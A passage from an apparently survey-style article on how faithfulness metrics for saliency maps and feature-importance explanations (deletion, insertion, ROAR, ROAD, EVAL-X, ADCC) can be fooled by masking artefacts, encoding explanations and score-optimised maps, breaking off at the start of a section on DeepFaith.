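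Nobody appears to have tried this with SHAPE, although Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method at about $50 per task. If people who had studied SHAPE's maps predicted ResNet50's outputs better than people who had seen none, the splotches would contain information that the researchers missed when they looked at them. If they did no better, the maps would not help them with that task. The maps might still be faithful, but only experiments on the network could show that.

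## How can a masked image reward a map that misses the evidence?

Deletion and insertion tests feed a network partly erased photographs, which can change its confidence for reasons unrelated to the evidence. A photograph with grey holes is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images the network was trained on, so confidence can fall because the image is damaged. The shape of the erased or restored area can also act as evidence. For example, a network might classify a restored oval as a balloon.

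### Damage

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet50 trained on normal photographs classified 76.68% of normal test images correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. New ResNet50s trained from scratch on altered photographs classified 63.53% of the altered test images correctly. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the image, but the original network could hardly use it.

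A random choice of pixels can therefore produce a steep deletion curve. The RISE and SHAPE papers lack a random baseline, but *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) provides one for different photographs. On 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a map of random numbers got a deletion score of 0.45. The best of nine saliency methods and variants got 0.37, but five did worse than the random map and one tied. Gupta and colleagues conclude that deletion gives little signal on data like this.

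They also tried a map that marks a blob in the centre of every picture. It did badly on deletion (0.66), but its insertion score of 0.74 was close to the best method's 0.80 and far above the random map's 0.45. This is probably because photographers put their subject in the middle. So scattered maps seem to have an unearned advantage on deletion, and compact central maps on insertion. Scatter may explain part of SHAPE's deletion scores, but it would not explain why SHAPE's maps also beat Grad-CAM on insertion.

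Gupta and colleagues write that trained networks mostly keep working on masked images. This probably differs from the 0.5% result because the masks were different. Hooker and colleagues left isolated pixels surrounded by average colour, while the masks that Gupta and colleagues favour keep connected regions.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that damaging an image is a problem because the size of the resulting drop in confidence depends on things the model never learned. One could deny that the damage is a problem at all, since a network that loses confidence when some pixels are greyed out needed those pixels to be something other than grey. The paper accepts this reasoning about the cause of the drop, which it says is unambiguous with a single trained model.

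Their example is a language model that learns to label single words as positive or negative. To test how much a word matters, a researcher replaces it with a placeholder that never appeared in the training data. Suppose the model gives "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The word's importance is 0.45 if the model's random starting weights happen to make it output 0.5 for the placeholder, but only 0.05 if they make it output 0.9. The explanation then mostly reflects a random seed, when people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data. Faithfulness scores computed from inputs with such placeholders have the same defect.

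### Masks that argue for the wrong label

Gupta and colleagues showed that a mask alone can raise a network's probability for a wrong label. They took photographs of a ship and a bird from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. The network gave the correct label a probability of at least 0.99 for both images, and gave "cat" for the ship and "frog" for the bird at most 0.00001. They then searched for masks that would make the network predict those wrong labels, filling the hidden area with grey to score them. The area under the insertion curve reached 0.18 for "cat" and 0.71 for "frog". Masks for the correct labels reached about 0.94 for "ship" and 0.90 for "bird", so the "frog" mask did not score much lower than the "bird" mask.

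The search penalised total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values in the mask. This penalty discourages speckled masks, and earlier researchers had recommended it to prevent such artefacts.

Gupta and colleagues point out that the positions of the grey pixels can carry a signal. A mask could cut a frog's outline from a bird's feathers. But a mask can also change the prediction by hiding evidence, as their linear example shows. Suppose a classifier adds up four contributions of +5, +3, −2 and −1 and predicts "bird" because the total is positive. A mask that keeps only the last two gives a total of −3, so the prediction changes. This happens because the mask hides the evidence for "bird", and its shape plays no part. The CIFAR-10 figures don't show how much of the 0.71 came from outlines and how much from hidden evidence.

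### Completeness and soundness

In logic, a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can prove no false ones. Gupta and colleagues treat a saliency map as a proof that the network assigns the image a certain label. The insertion test checks completeness by testing whether the marked pixels can produce that label. It doesn't check soundness, which would require testing whether the same method could make an equally good map for a label the network rejects.

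Write f for the network's probability for a label on the full image, and g for the insertion area of the map for that label, with grey as the replacement value. A method is α-complete and β-sound on that image and label if

g ≥ α · f and g ≤ f / β.

Both α and β are at most 1, and values near 1 are better. The corresponding scores are

completeness = min(1, g / f)

soundness = min(1, f / g)

so a good map has an insertion area close to the network's actual confidence, and a larger area is no longer always better. In the experiments, g counts as at least 0.01 in the first formula and f as at least 0.001 in the second, which keeps tiny probabilities from dominating the results. Even with this allowance, the frog mask gets a soundness of 0.001/0.71, or about 0.001. A method's overall score takes the worst label for each image and averages over images.

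In their worked example, the network gives an ImageNet photograph 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". They compare their own method, at two strengths of the total variation penalty, with an older method that trains a separate network to draw masks.

| | Strong penalty | Weak penalty | Mask-drawing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion area, "desk" | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Insertion area, "desktop computer" | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
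| Completeness, worst of the two labels | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Soundness, worst of the two labels | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The weak penalty gives the best insertion area for "desk". It also gives "desktop computer" more than twice the support the network gave it, which lowers its soundness to 0.44.

The results on Imagenette follow the same pattern. By default, the method searches for a small mask that makes the network confident of a given label while pixels from another, random photograph fill the hidden area. It uses the strong penalty and enlarges a coarse mask to the size of the image.

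| Method | Insertion | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Weak penalty | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Full-resolution mask | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Grey filling during the search | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Mask-drawing network | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Central blob | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random map | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

The two variants with the highest insertion scores have poor soundness, worse than the random map's. Someone choosing by insertion would therefore pick the settings that can also produce maps supporting wrong labels. Smoothness and coarse masks reduce completeness only a little and improve soundness a lot, which is a reason to use them apart from how the maps look. Gupta and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. If the coordinates come in random order and a mask must be one unbroken run of suitable length, then with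 high probability some run supports the correct label and none supports the wrong one. Intuitively, a long enough run is a fair sample of the evidence, so it can't leave out only the evidence against a label.

A mask-drawing network can also raise its soundness score by making a map for the top label and returning it for every other label, so that it never makes a map to support a wrong label. When Gupta and colleagues made their own method do this, its soundness rose sharply and its completeness did not fall. They suggest also checking completeness on the labels other than the top one, where methods that reuse a map do badly. SHAPE's maps for different classes can be nearly identical, so soundness alone might not penalize it.

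The definition can also penalize an accurate map. Suppose a network is given a photograph of a dog and a cat and returns 0.95 for "dog" and 0.05 for "cat". The probabilities must add up to one, so the high score for "dog" keeps the score for "cat" low. A map for "cat" that marks the cat will uncover it before the dog, so the network will give "cat" a high probability for much of the insertion test, and the map will count as unsound. The desk photograph may be another example, if it shows a computer on the desk. Gupta and colleagues leave images with several correct labels to future work. This objection doesn't apply to the frog mask, because that image contained no frog.

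### Explanations that encode the answer

In a deletion or insertion test the network is fixed, so the shape of a mask can matter only if the network already responds to such shapes. The danger is greater when a network can learn what the masks mean. Some explanation methods train two networks together, a selector that picks a few features of each input and a predictor that sees only those features. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained one such method, L2X, on images of handwritten digits and let it select only one pixel per image. The predictor still named the right digit 96.0% of the time, against 97.8% for a network that saw whole images.

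The value of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, but the selector processes the whole image, so it can identify the digit and pick a pixel whose *position* stands for it. The 784 positions are more than enough to encode ten digits. In an encoding explanation like this, the choice of features signals the label, though the features themselves carry little evidence for it. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises every extra feature, then the best solution selects at most one feature per input.

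A selector can also omit a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues imagine a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. Heart imaging is informative when a patient's level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, and a chest X-ray is more useful when the level is normal. The selector can use the troponin level to choose the appropriate scan and then leave troponin out, because the predictor can infer the level from the kind of scan it receives. In synthetic data where one feature played this role, L2X selected that feature for only 24% to 62% of inputs, although it mattered for all of them.

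Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe the same problem in text, using the term "Trojan explanations" for explanations that carry information in a form the reader would not expect. For example, the highlighted words might sit at the start of a review when the verdict is positive and at the end when it is negative. They might contain commas for one class and full stops for another, or one class might be the default whenever the highlight contains no evidence for the others. Such a highlight is perfectly faithful by a common standard, because the predictor saw only the highlighted words.

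To find out whether this happens in practice, they tried to predict models' decisions from the positions of the highlighted words, without the words. For one system, the predictions were right for 69% of film reviews, against 50% for guessing, and for 41% of news articles in four classes, against 25%. The length of the highlights and their counts of punctuation marks and capital letters also predicted decisions better than the same measures of the full text, by about 7 points on film reviews. They note that this doesn't prove that the predictors used these signals. Positions could also be informative for innocent reasons, for example if unhappy reviewers save their verdict for the last line.

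They describe a related failure that involves no code. A selector can base its decision on one passage and then highlight another that will lead the predictor to the same answer. The highlighted passage looks sensible and contains real evidence, but not the evidence the selector used to decide.

Ordinary saliency methods can also encode answers, without a selector that learns to do so. In *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) built datasets from logical formulas, so they knew which inputs could determine each answer, and added irrelevant inputs. They trained networks on these datasets, focused on those that reached 100% accuracy, and applied 12 saliency methods, including Grad-CAM. Then they hid the inputs with low scores and trained new networks on the rest. The new networks often did better than the remaining inputs logically allowed. Some gave different answers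 for cases with the same relevant inputs left, so the difference had to come from the pattern of the remaining inputs and gaps.

The effect was most consistent for formulas built on XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. As a made-up example of how it could arise, suppose a saliency method ranks the first of two inputs higher when their XOR is true and the second higher when it is false. The value of one input alone reveals nothing about the XOR, but if a researcher keeps only the top-ranked input, a new network can infer the answer from which input is missing. Schwenke and Atzmueller don't know why real methods behave like this. They tested artificial data, but if a method fails on simple logic, there is little reason to trust it on photographs.

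### Retraining on the erased images

Hooker and colleagues proposed a direct repair for damage, called ROAR, for remove and retrain. If erased images are unfamiliar to the network, one can make them familiar:

1. Train a network and make a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In every image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. Repeat this for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.
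3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered training set.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall is better.

Hooker and colleagues tested three popular methods: plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph. On three datasets, removing the pixels these methods ranked highest lowered the retrained networks' accuracy less than removing random pixels did. Without retraining, all three methods had seemed to work. Two other methods did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients across those copies.

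ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 networks in total. A more basic weakness is that ROAR tests these new networks rather than the original one that the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

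Their own demonstration on artificial data shows where that reasoning can fail. Each input has 16 features,

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10,

and the label says whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features contain z. The random number η adds noise to all 16 features at once, in proportions given by d, and ε is a little independent noise. Hooker and colleagues rank the 12 features without z first, as the worst possible explanation. Without retraining, accuracy falls quickly when these features go, which they count as an error of the test. With ROAR, it stays level until all 12 are gone.

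But the original model does use those 12 features. With enough data, a least-squares fit gives weights proportional to a − c·d, where c = (a·d)/(|d|² + 0.01). For a feature without z, the weight is −c times its entry in d, which is almost never zero. The model uses these features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. Without them, the noise hides the signal and accuracy falls, so a faithful explanation should include the model's reliance on them. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the other four features alone. ROAR correctly identifies which features a new model would need, but not which ones the old model relied on.

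*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; latest version 2026) gives an even simpler example. The label is the result of the first of two coin flips, and an informative map marks the first coin or the second, depending on the model. A processed map that always marks the first coin contains no information about any model. It still gets a better ROAR score than the informative map, because removing the first coin always removes the information that determines the label.

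They also found that ROAR favours compact masks. When they removed half of each bird photograph and retrained, accuracy was 71% if the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% if they formed one random rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62% and 5%. A retrained network can probably fill in scattered pixels from their neighbours, but not a missing head. Retraining seems to replace an advantage for scattered maps with an advantage for compact ones.

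This casts some doubt on the methods that score best on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels spread across the image, but they left the reason for future work. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the total variation of a method's masks accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in ROAR accuracy between methods. Blurring the maps, using no information from the network, improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons. In 2021, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* had already reported that smoothing its own method's maps raised their ROAR result to the level of Grad-CAM's.

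Song and colleagues rely on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that shows blurring a map can't add information about the network. But blurring can remove noise and so make the existing information more useful for ranking pixels, in which case the map would deserve a better score. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of a bias, since they contain no information about the network.

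Mask shapes can also distort ROAR scores. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a task in which a network must say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so masking leaves a hole where the object was, and a retrained network can answer from the hole's position. Accuracy doesn't fall, and ROAR gives the good map a bad score. To see how common such signals are, they trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values, for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

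### Making the holes harder to see

Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information with an equation. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, and let I measure how much one quantity reveals about another. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, the first term is the information about the class that the visible pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information about the class that the mask alone provides. The third is what the mask would add if the altered image were already known. If every hole is the same grey, the mask can be recovered from the image, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's information about the class.

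Their fix, ROAD (remove and debias), fills in the missing pixels so that a network can't easily detect them. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours are 100, 100, 100 and 160 and the diagonal ones are all 100, the pixel becomes 460/6 + 400/12 = 110. Where neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels as exact averages of their neighbours.

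Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods by removing the most important pixels first, and again by removing the least important first. With a constant filling and retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, so a method's place in one did not help predict its place in the other. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. The new filling also reduced the effect of retraining. When the most important pixels were removed first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. ROAD therefore skips retraining and tests the original network. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

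Agreement between the two orders is weaker evidence than it looks, because necessity and sufficiency can favour different maps. A correct pair of tests should therefore sometimes disagree, and Rong and colleagues concede that perfect agreement might not be desirable. Like blur, filling a hole from its surroundings restores some of what the test is supposed to remove. This filling works best on scattered pixels, since a large hole becomes a smooth patch that looks little like a photograph. ROAD also doesn't remove the preference for blurry maps. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, blurring the maps improved the average result in 78 of 81 comparisons.

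### Training the network on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues change the original model instead of the filling. During training, they add a second copy of every text, with the same label but only a random 5% to 50% of its words visible, so the model is already familiar with masked texts when an explanation is tested. On six text datasets, accuracy on normal inputs fell by 0.7 points on average. The explanation is tested on the same model that people actually use for predictions, and a researcher can evaluate a single explanation, which ROAR doesn't allow.

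Random masks should also help against encoding. Because the words are masked at random, the pattern of gaps is unrelated to the label, and training does not reward the model for using it.

This repair has to happen before deployment, so it can't be used to evaluate explanations of a network already trained in the usual way, such as the ResNet50 in the SHAPE experiments. Retraining such a network may change which evidence it relies on. Masks from a saliency method also aren't random, so a text with every word of praise removed may still be unusual for a model trained on many texts with random gaps.

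### A separate evaluator

Jethani and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and train a second one, EVAL-X, to judge selections of features. EVAL-X learns to predict the true label from inputs that keep each feature with probability 0.5. As in masked training, the pattern of missing features carries no information about the label, so EVAL-X cannot learn a selector's code. Given the single pixels that L2X selected, EVAL-X was 11.4% accurate, about the same as guessing among ten digits. They also built a selector, REAL-X, whose predictor trains on random selections in the same way. REAL-X's accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

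The difference also appeared on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. L2X reached 75% accuracy with its own predictor but 54% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

EVAL-X only partly avoids the out-of-distribution problem. With 784 pixels, its training masks keep 392 on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so its training included practically no inputs with one pixel, and its outputs for very small selections are extrapolations. However, Jethani and colleagues compared it with separate models trained for each subset of features and found similar results. Hase and colleagues raise a different objection, that a separate evaluator may not reflect what the original model does.

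*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* turns that objection into an attack. The paper shows how to raise comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores by altering the model. It also gives two ways to satisfy EVAL-X with explanations that use nothing from the model except its predicted label. The simpler one counts how often each word occurs in positive and negative film reviews. If the model predicts "positive", the explanation consists of the words in the review that are most typical of positive reviews. The model's own accuracy was 92.5%, and the paper treats a drop of more than 10% under EVAL-X as a sign of encoding.

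| Words in the explanation | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

EVAL-X fails to flag these explanations when they contain ten or more words. The other attack queries EVAL-X directly and picks any single word for which it returns the predicted label, so EVAL-X's accuracy exactly matches the model's. An attacker without access to EVAL-X can train copies of it, since the recipe and the data are available. Explanations based on a vote among four copies passed both of the paper's checks when they contained 50 or more words.

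The paper calls all of these encodings because the explanation depends only on the predicted label, but the word-count attack is milder. A word like "superb" is good evidence that a review is positive, and EVAL-X correctly treats it as evidence. L2X's pixels carried almost no evidence, and EVAL-X detected that. But EVAL-X can't detect whether the model used "superb", because it doesn't query the model. A classifier that judged reviews by their length would get the same explanations and pass the same test, as long as its predictions were equally accurate.

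## What happens when explanations are optimised for the score?

The word-count attack on EVAL-X worked because its designers knew how the explanations would be scored. Anyone who knows a metric's formula can build a similar attack by hand, by search or by training a network. Some of the resulting explanations are obviously useless, but others are hard to fault.

### Fake-CAM

The crudest case involves Average Drop and Average Increase, two metrics that researchers often report for Grad-CAM and its relatives. Both multiply the photograph by its saliency map, scaled to run from 0 to 1, so that unimportant pixels go dark. Write y for the class probability on the full photograph and o for the probability on the darkened one. For one photograph,

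drop = 100 · max(0, y − o) / y

Average Drop is the mean of this drop over many photographs, and lower is better. Average Increase is the percentage of photographs for which o is greater than y, and higher is better. If darkening lowers "goldfish" from 0.9 to 0.6, the drop is 33%. If "goldfish" rises to 0.95 instead, the drop is 0 and the photograph counts towards Average Increase.

To show how little these metrics can mean, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built a map called Fake-CAM. It is 1 everywhere except at the top-left pixel, where it is 0, so the "darkened" photograph is the original without one corner. They tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, next to Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, a relative that sets its weights from the network's confidence on masked images instead of from gradients. These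 are the results for ResNet50, in percent:

| Metric | Fake-CAM | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 0.38 | 32.99 | 8.61 |
| Average Increase (higher is better) | 47.54 | 24.27 | 46.00 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 38.06 | 17.49 | 13.33 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 38.72 | 48.48 | 54.16 |

Fake-CAM has the best Average Drop on all six networks in the paper. Poppi and colleagues write that it also has the best Average Increase on all six, but their table shows this for only four. Removing one corner pixel changes the confidence only slightly, and raises it nearly as often as it lowers it. Because Average Increase counts any rise, a score near 50 is about what such a meaningless change should produce.

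Fake-CAM does badly on deletion and insertion, so a map that fools one metric needn't fool the others. Nearly all its pixels are tied, so the order in which they are deleted or inserted depends on how the program breaks ties, which is probably why its two scores are almost equal. But using several metrics doesn't always protect against fake maps. On VGG16, Fake-CAM's insertion score of 35.70 beats Grad-CAM's 19.56, although Grad-CAM did far better on that network in the RISE paper.

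Poppi and colleagues propose a combined score, ADCC, with two new ingredients. Coherency is the correlation between the map of the photograph and the map of the darkened photograph, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Complexity is in effect the average brightness of the map. With all three quantities as fractions,

ADCC = 3 / ( 1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop) )

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it falls to nearly zero if any one of its parts does. Grad-CAM on ResNet50 has a coherency of 0.828 and a complexity of 0.222, which gives an ADCC of 3 / (1.21 + 1.29 + 1.49), or 0.75. Fake-CAM has perfect coherency and almost no drop, but its complexity is practically 1. This makes the middle term, 1 / (1 − complexity), so large that the ADCC is 0.0001.

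This stops Fake-CAM, but the score still doesn't measure faithfulness. Any map that never changes has perfect coherency. For example, a map could be a fixed blob in the centre of every picture, with an average brightness of 0.4. If the network's confidence fell by 20% when it was given only the part of the picture under the blob, the ADCC would be 3 / (1 + 1.67 + 1.25), or 0.77, slightly above Grad-CAM's.

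Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, repeats the warning about Fake-CAM and calls for better metrics, but still uses ADCC as a main measure. One baseline gives every activation map a random weight, so its output shows where the network's filters responded but contains no information about the class. Its ADCC score on ResNet50 is 48.8, compared with 78.6 for Grad-CAM and 78.8 for the new method.

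### Searching for the best explanation of a sentence

Nobody would use Fake-CAM to understand a network. It is harder to dismiss an explanation that a computer finds by looking for the best possible score. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, point out that computing a comprehensiveness or sufficiency score takes only the model, the input and the explanation. Whoever makes the explanation has all three, and can therefore try out candidates and keep the best. They call such metrics solvable. An explanation e\* solves a metric m for an input x if

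m(x, e\*) ≥ m(x, e) for every possible explanation e,

with the metric written so that higher is better.

Some familiar explanation methods already get the best possible score on a metric. Occlusion, for example, scores each word by how much the prediction changes when that word alone is removed. One published metric is the rank correlation between the words' scores and these same changes, so occlusion always gets a perfect 1.

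For the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, only the ranking of the words matters. A 19-word sentence has about 10¹⁷ rankings, too many to try. But both scores are averages of terms that depend only on which words hold the top places, so a half-finished ranking already has a partial score. Zhou and Shah use this in a beam search that maximises the comprehensiveness score minus the sufficiency score:

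1. Try each word as the most important one. Record the model's output without that word and its output for that word alone.
2. Keep the 100 best partial rankings, or all of them if there are fewer.
3. Extend each one by every word that it doesn't yet contain, and add the new terms to its total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rankings are complete, then return the best.

They tested this on a language model that classifies film-review sentences with an average length of 19 words. They average their scores over every possible number of removed words, instead of over the five percentages that DeYoung and colleagues use.

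| Method | Comprehensiveness score (higher is better) | Sufficiency score (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search takes 4.4 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.8 for LIME. A version that keeps only the best partial ranking gets a difference of 0.697 in 0.4 seconds. LIME's comprehensiveness score was already nine tenths of the way from random to the best score the search found, so there was little room for improvement.

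Zhou and Shah suggest that one explanation might be optimal on both scores, since theirs did best on both, but this can't be true in general. In the earlier model with two pairs of patches, no order is best on both tests. The difference between the two scores is also zero for every order, so the search would return an arbitrary one.

### Did the search exploit the metric?

An explanation might get the best score because of quirks in the metric or the model. Zhou and Shah checked for this in several ways and found little sign of it.

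They first scored the explanations on four other metrics. The search did best on one of these, the fraction of words that must be removed before the predicted label changes, with 25.2% against LIME's 28.1%. It was slightly behind LIME on another and clearly behind on a third. On the fourth, random rankings scored best, which they trace to a flaw in the metric. These results are only moderately reassuring, because all these metrics are based on how the prediction changes when words are deleted. An explanation that exploited the model's reaction to broken sentences could therefore do well on several of them.

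Next they added random noise to the ranks. If a word ranked high only because removing it happened to disrupt the model's prediction for one particular partly deleted sentence, small changes to the ranks should sharply lower the score. The search's scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods on two metrics, but the search still had the best comprehensiveness score when the noise had a standard deviation of four places.

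In the third test, Zhou and Shah gave the sentences random labels, inserted text that revealed the label, and retrained the model, which then had to rely on the inserted text. A good explanation should rank those words at the top. When the insertions were single words such as "terrible" or "excellent", the search found them every time, as did LIME and occlusion. When whole sentences were inserted for only one of the two labels, 92% of the search's top-ranked words were correct, the best result of any method (LIME got 84%). When both labels had inserted sentences, the search got 67%, behind LIME and occlusion at 72% and plain gradients at 70%. Zhou and Shah explain that deleting words turns a sentence with an insertion into one without, which matches the setup where only one label has insertions but not the one where both do.

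The planted-word test gives stronger evidence than the other tests because it uses what Zhou and Shah call privileged information. The researcher knows what the model must rely on, but the explainer has no access to that information. Similarly, a test of predictions compares the model's answer with a label that the model hasn't seen. Deletion and insertion have no hidden answer, so the explainer can run the whole test in advance. However, researchers can only plant fairly simple mechanisms, and a method that recovers those might still fail on what a network learns from ordinary data.

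Experiments on text also provide contrary evidence. Hase and colleagues searched for high-scoring explanations on two versions of each model, one trained normally and one also trained on masked texts. Their best method runs ten searches, each starting from a random subset of words. At each step, it tries a nearby subset and moves there if the score improves. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, its comprehensiveness score was 72.8 points for the normal models and 47.8 for those also trained on masked texts. Hase and colleagues conclude that the metrics are easier to optimise when a model has not been trained on masked texts, because it is then easier to find a subset that sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1. Training on masked texts also reduced the search's lead over LIME on this score on four of the five datasets in their main table. On BoolQ, the lead fell from 21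 points to 12.

Another possible reason is that a model trained on masked texts may have learned to predict from fewer words, and would then lose less confidence when the important ones are removed. But the result suggests that some of a search's gain on an ordinary model comes from the model handling masked texts poorly. Even random search benefits from this, as drawing random subsets and keeping the best one beat LIME on the sufficiency score in nine of ten comparisons.

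### From 19 words to 50,176 pixels

A clean result on short sentences doesn't carry over to photographs. A 19-word sentence has about half a million subsets of words, and most words mean something on their own, whereas a 50,176-pixel photograph has vastly more subsets and a single pixel means almost nothing. Scattered changes can swing a network's confidence, so a search over single pixels could find what amounts to an adversarial attack, with grey dots in place of the usual faint noise, and it would score well on the deletion test.

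The obvious version of that search ranks every pixel by repeatedly choosing the best next one, but this takes too much computation because it means trying 1.26 billion candidates. The same search over 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels means trying 19,306. Image methods therefore mostly search over patches or larger regions, which also gives them less room to exploit the network.

*Less is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from an existing saliency map, groups patches of similar rank into regions (25 of them in one setup), and picks regions one at a time to maximise a sum of four quantities. Two of these resemble the tests: one is high if the chosen regions alone produce internal features like those of the target, and the other is high if the rest of the image doesn't. The other two favour regions that differ from one another and images that the network finds familiar. The paper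 argues that the sum is submodular, meaning that a region adds less the more regions have already been chosen. For such functions, picking greedily reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible value. This guarantee doesn't cover the insertion score, because a class probability needn't have diminishing returns. For example, a beak may add nothing until the head is visible too.

The method improved the deletion and insertion scores of all six starting maps on all three datasets. For Grad-CAM on photographs of celebrities' faces, deletion fell from 0.287 to 0.155 and insertion rose from 0.372 to 0.493. The search did much worse without a starting map. On bird photographs divided into 100 patches, it scored 0.102 on deletion and 0.616 on insertion, while the best starting map scored 0.065 and 0.684 before any search.

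Chen and colleagues also ran it on 400 bird photographs that the network had misclassified, to find the regions that most raised confidence in the true species. With 100 patches and no starting map, the average peak confidence was 0.52, about twice what an ordinary saliency map achieved. They interpreted the regions left out of the selection as the cause of the error. This may be right when the error came from a dark background. But the search also produced strong support for a label that the network had not predicted, which Gupta and colleagues' soundness test penalises. The obvious control would be to repeat the search for a randomly chosen wrong species. If confidence in that species also reached 0.5, the regions left out would explain very little about the error.

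Other methods aim at the two tests directly. Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA), by Walker and colleagues, searches for the best order of patches for each photograph separately. Schinagl and colleagues train a network, AHA, to draw maps with good scores. Sorting normally blocks this kind of training, because a small change in a map either leaves the order alone or swaps two places abruptly. They replace the sort with a soft version in which every region holds a fractional share of every place, so the training can adjust the map gradually to lower the deletion score and raise the insertion score. Their comparison on a vision transformer averages over black, grey and blurred replacement values:

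| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average Drop (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.2858 | 0.4982 | 84.3 | 0.014 |
| MDA | 0.1556 | 0.6112 | 48.7 | 13.6 |
| TIS | 0.1420 | 0.6381 | 11.2 | 1.2 |
| AHA | 0.1381 | 0.6112 | 15.9 | 0.016 |
| AHA, adjusted to each image | 0.1215 | 0.6485 | 12.5 | 0.55 |

TIS, which runs the transformer on subsets of the patches, beats MDA on both scores without optimising either. This may be because an order tuned to one replacement value loses some of its advantage when the score averages over three. Fake-CAM shows that Average Drop favours maps that leave most of the picture visible, so MDA's high Average Drop isn't necessarily a sign that it overfits to deletion and insertion. Its maps may mark less of the picture.

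To stop AHA from optimising single pixels, Schinagl and colleagues average its map during training over a grid of between 7 by 7 and 28 by 28 regions, shift the grid at random, and penalise isolated peaks. Otherwise, they write, the network could exploit fine-grained artefacts and target weaknesses of the particular architecture. They report that AHA also does well on ROAD, on Magnitude Aligned Scoring and at outlining objects, which is better evidence than its results on the two scores it was trained on. They concede that deletion and insertion are only proxies for quality.

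By July 2026, searching for explanations that score well was routine enough that *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) lists each search's insertion and deletion scores next to the number of model runs it uses.

### DeepFaith and the perfect map

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) go further in *DeepFaith* and treat the best-scoring map as the missing ground truth. They look for one map that is best on all ten of the faithfulness metrics they consider, including deletion and insertion.

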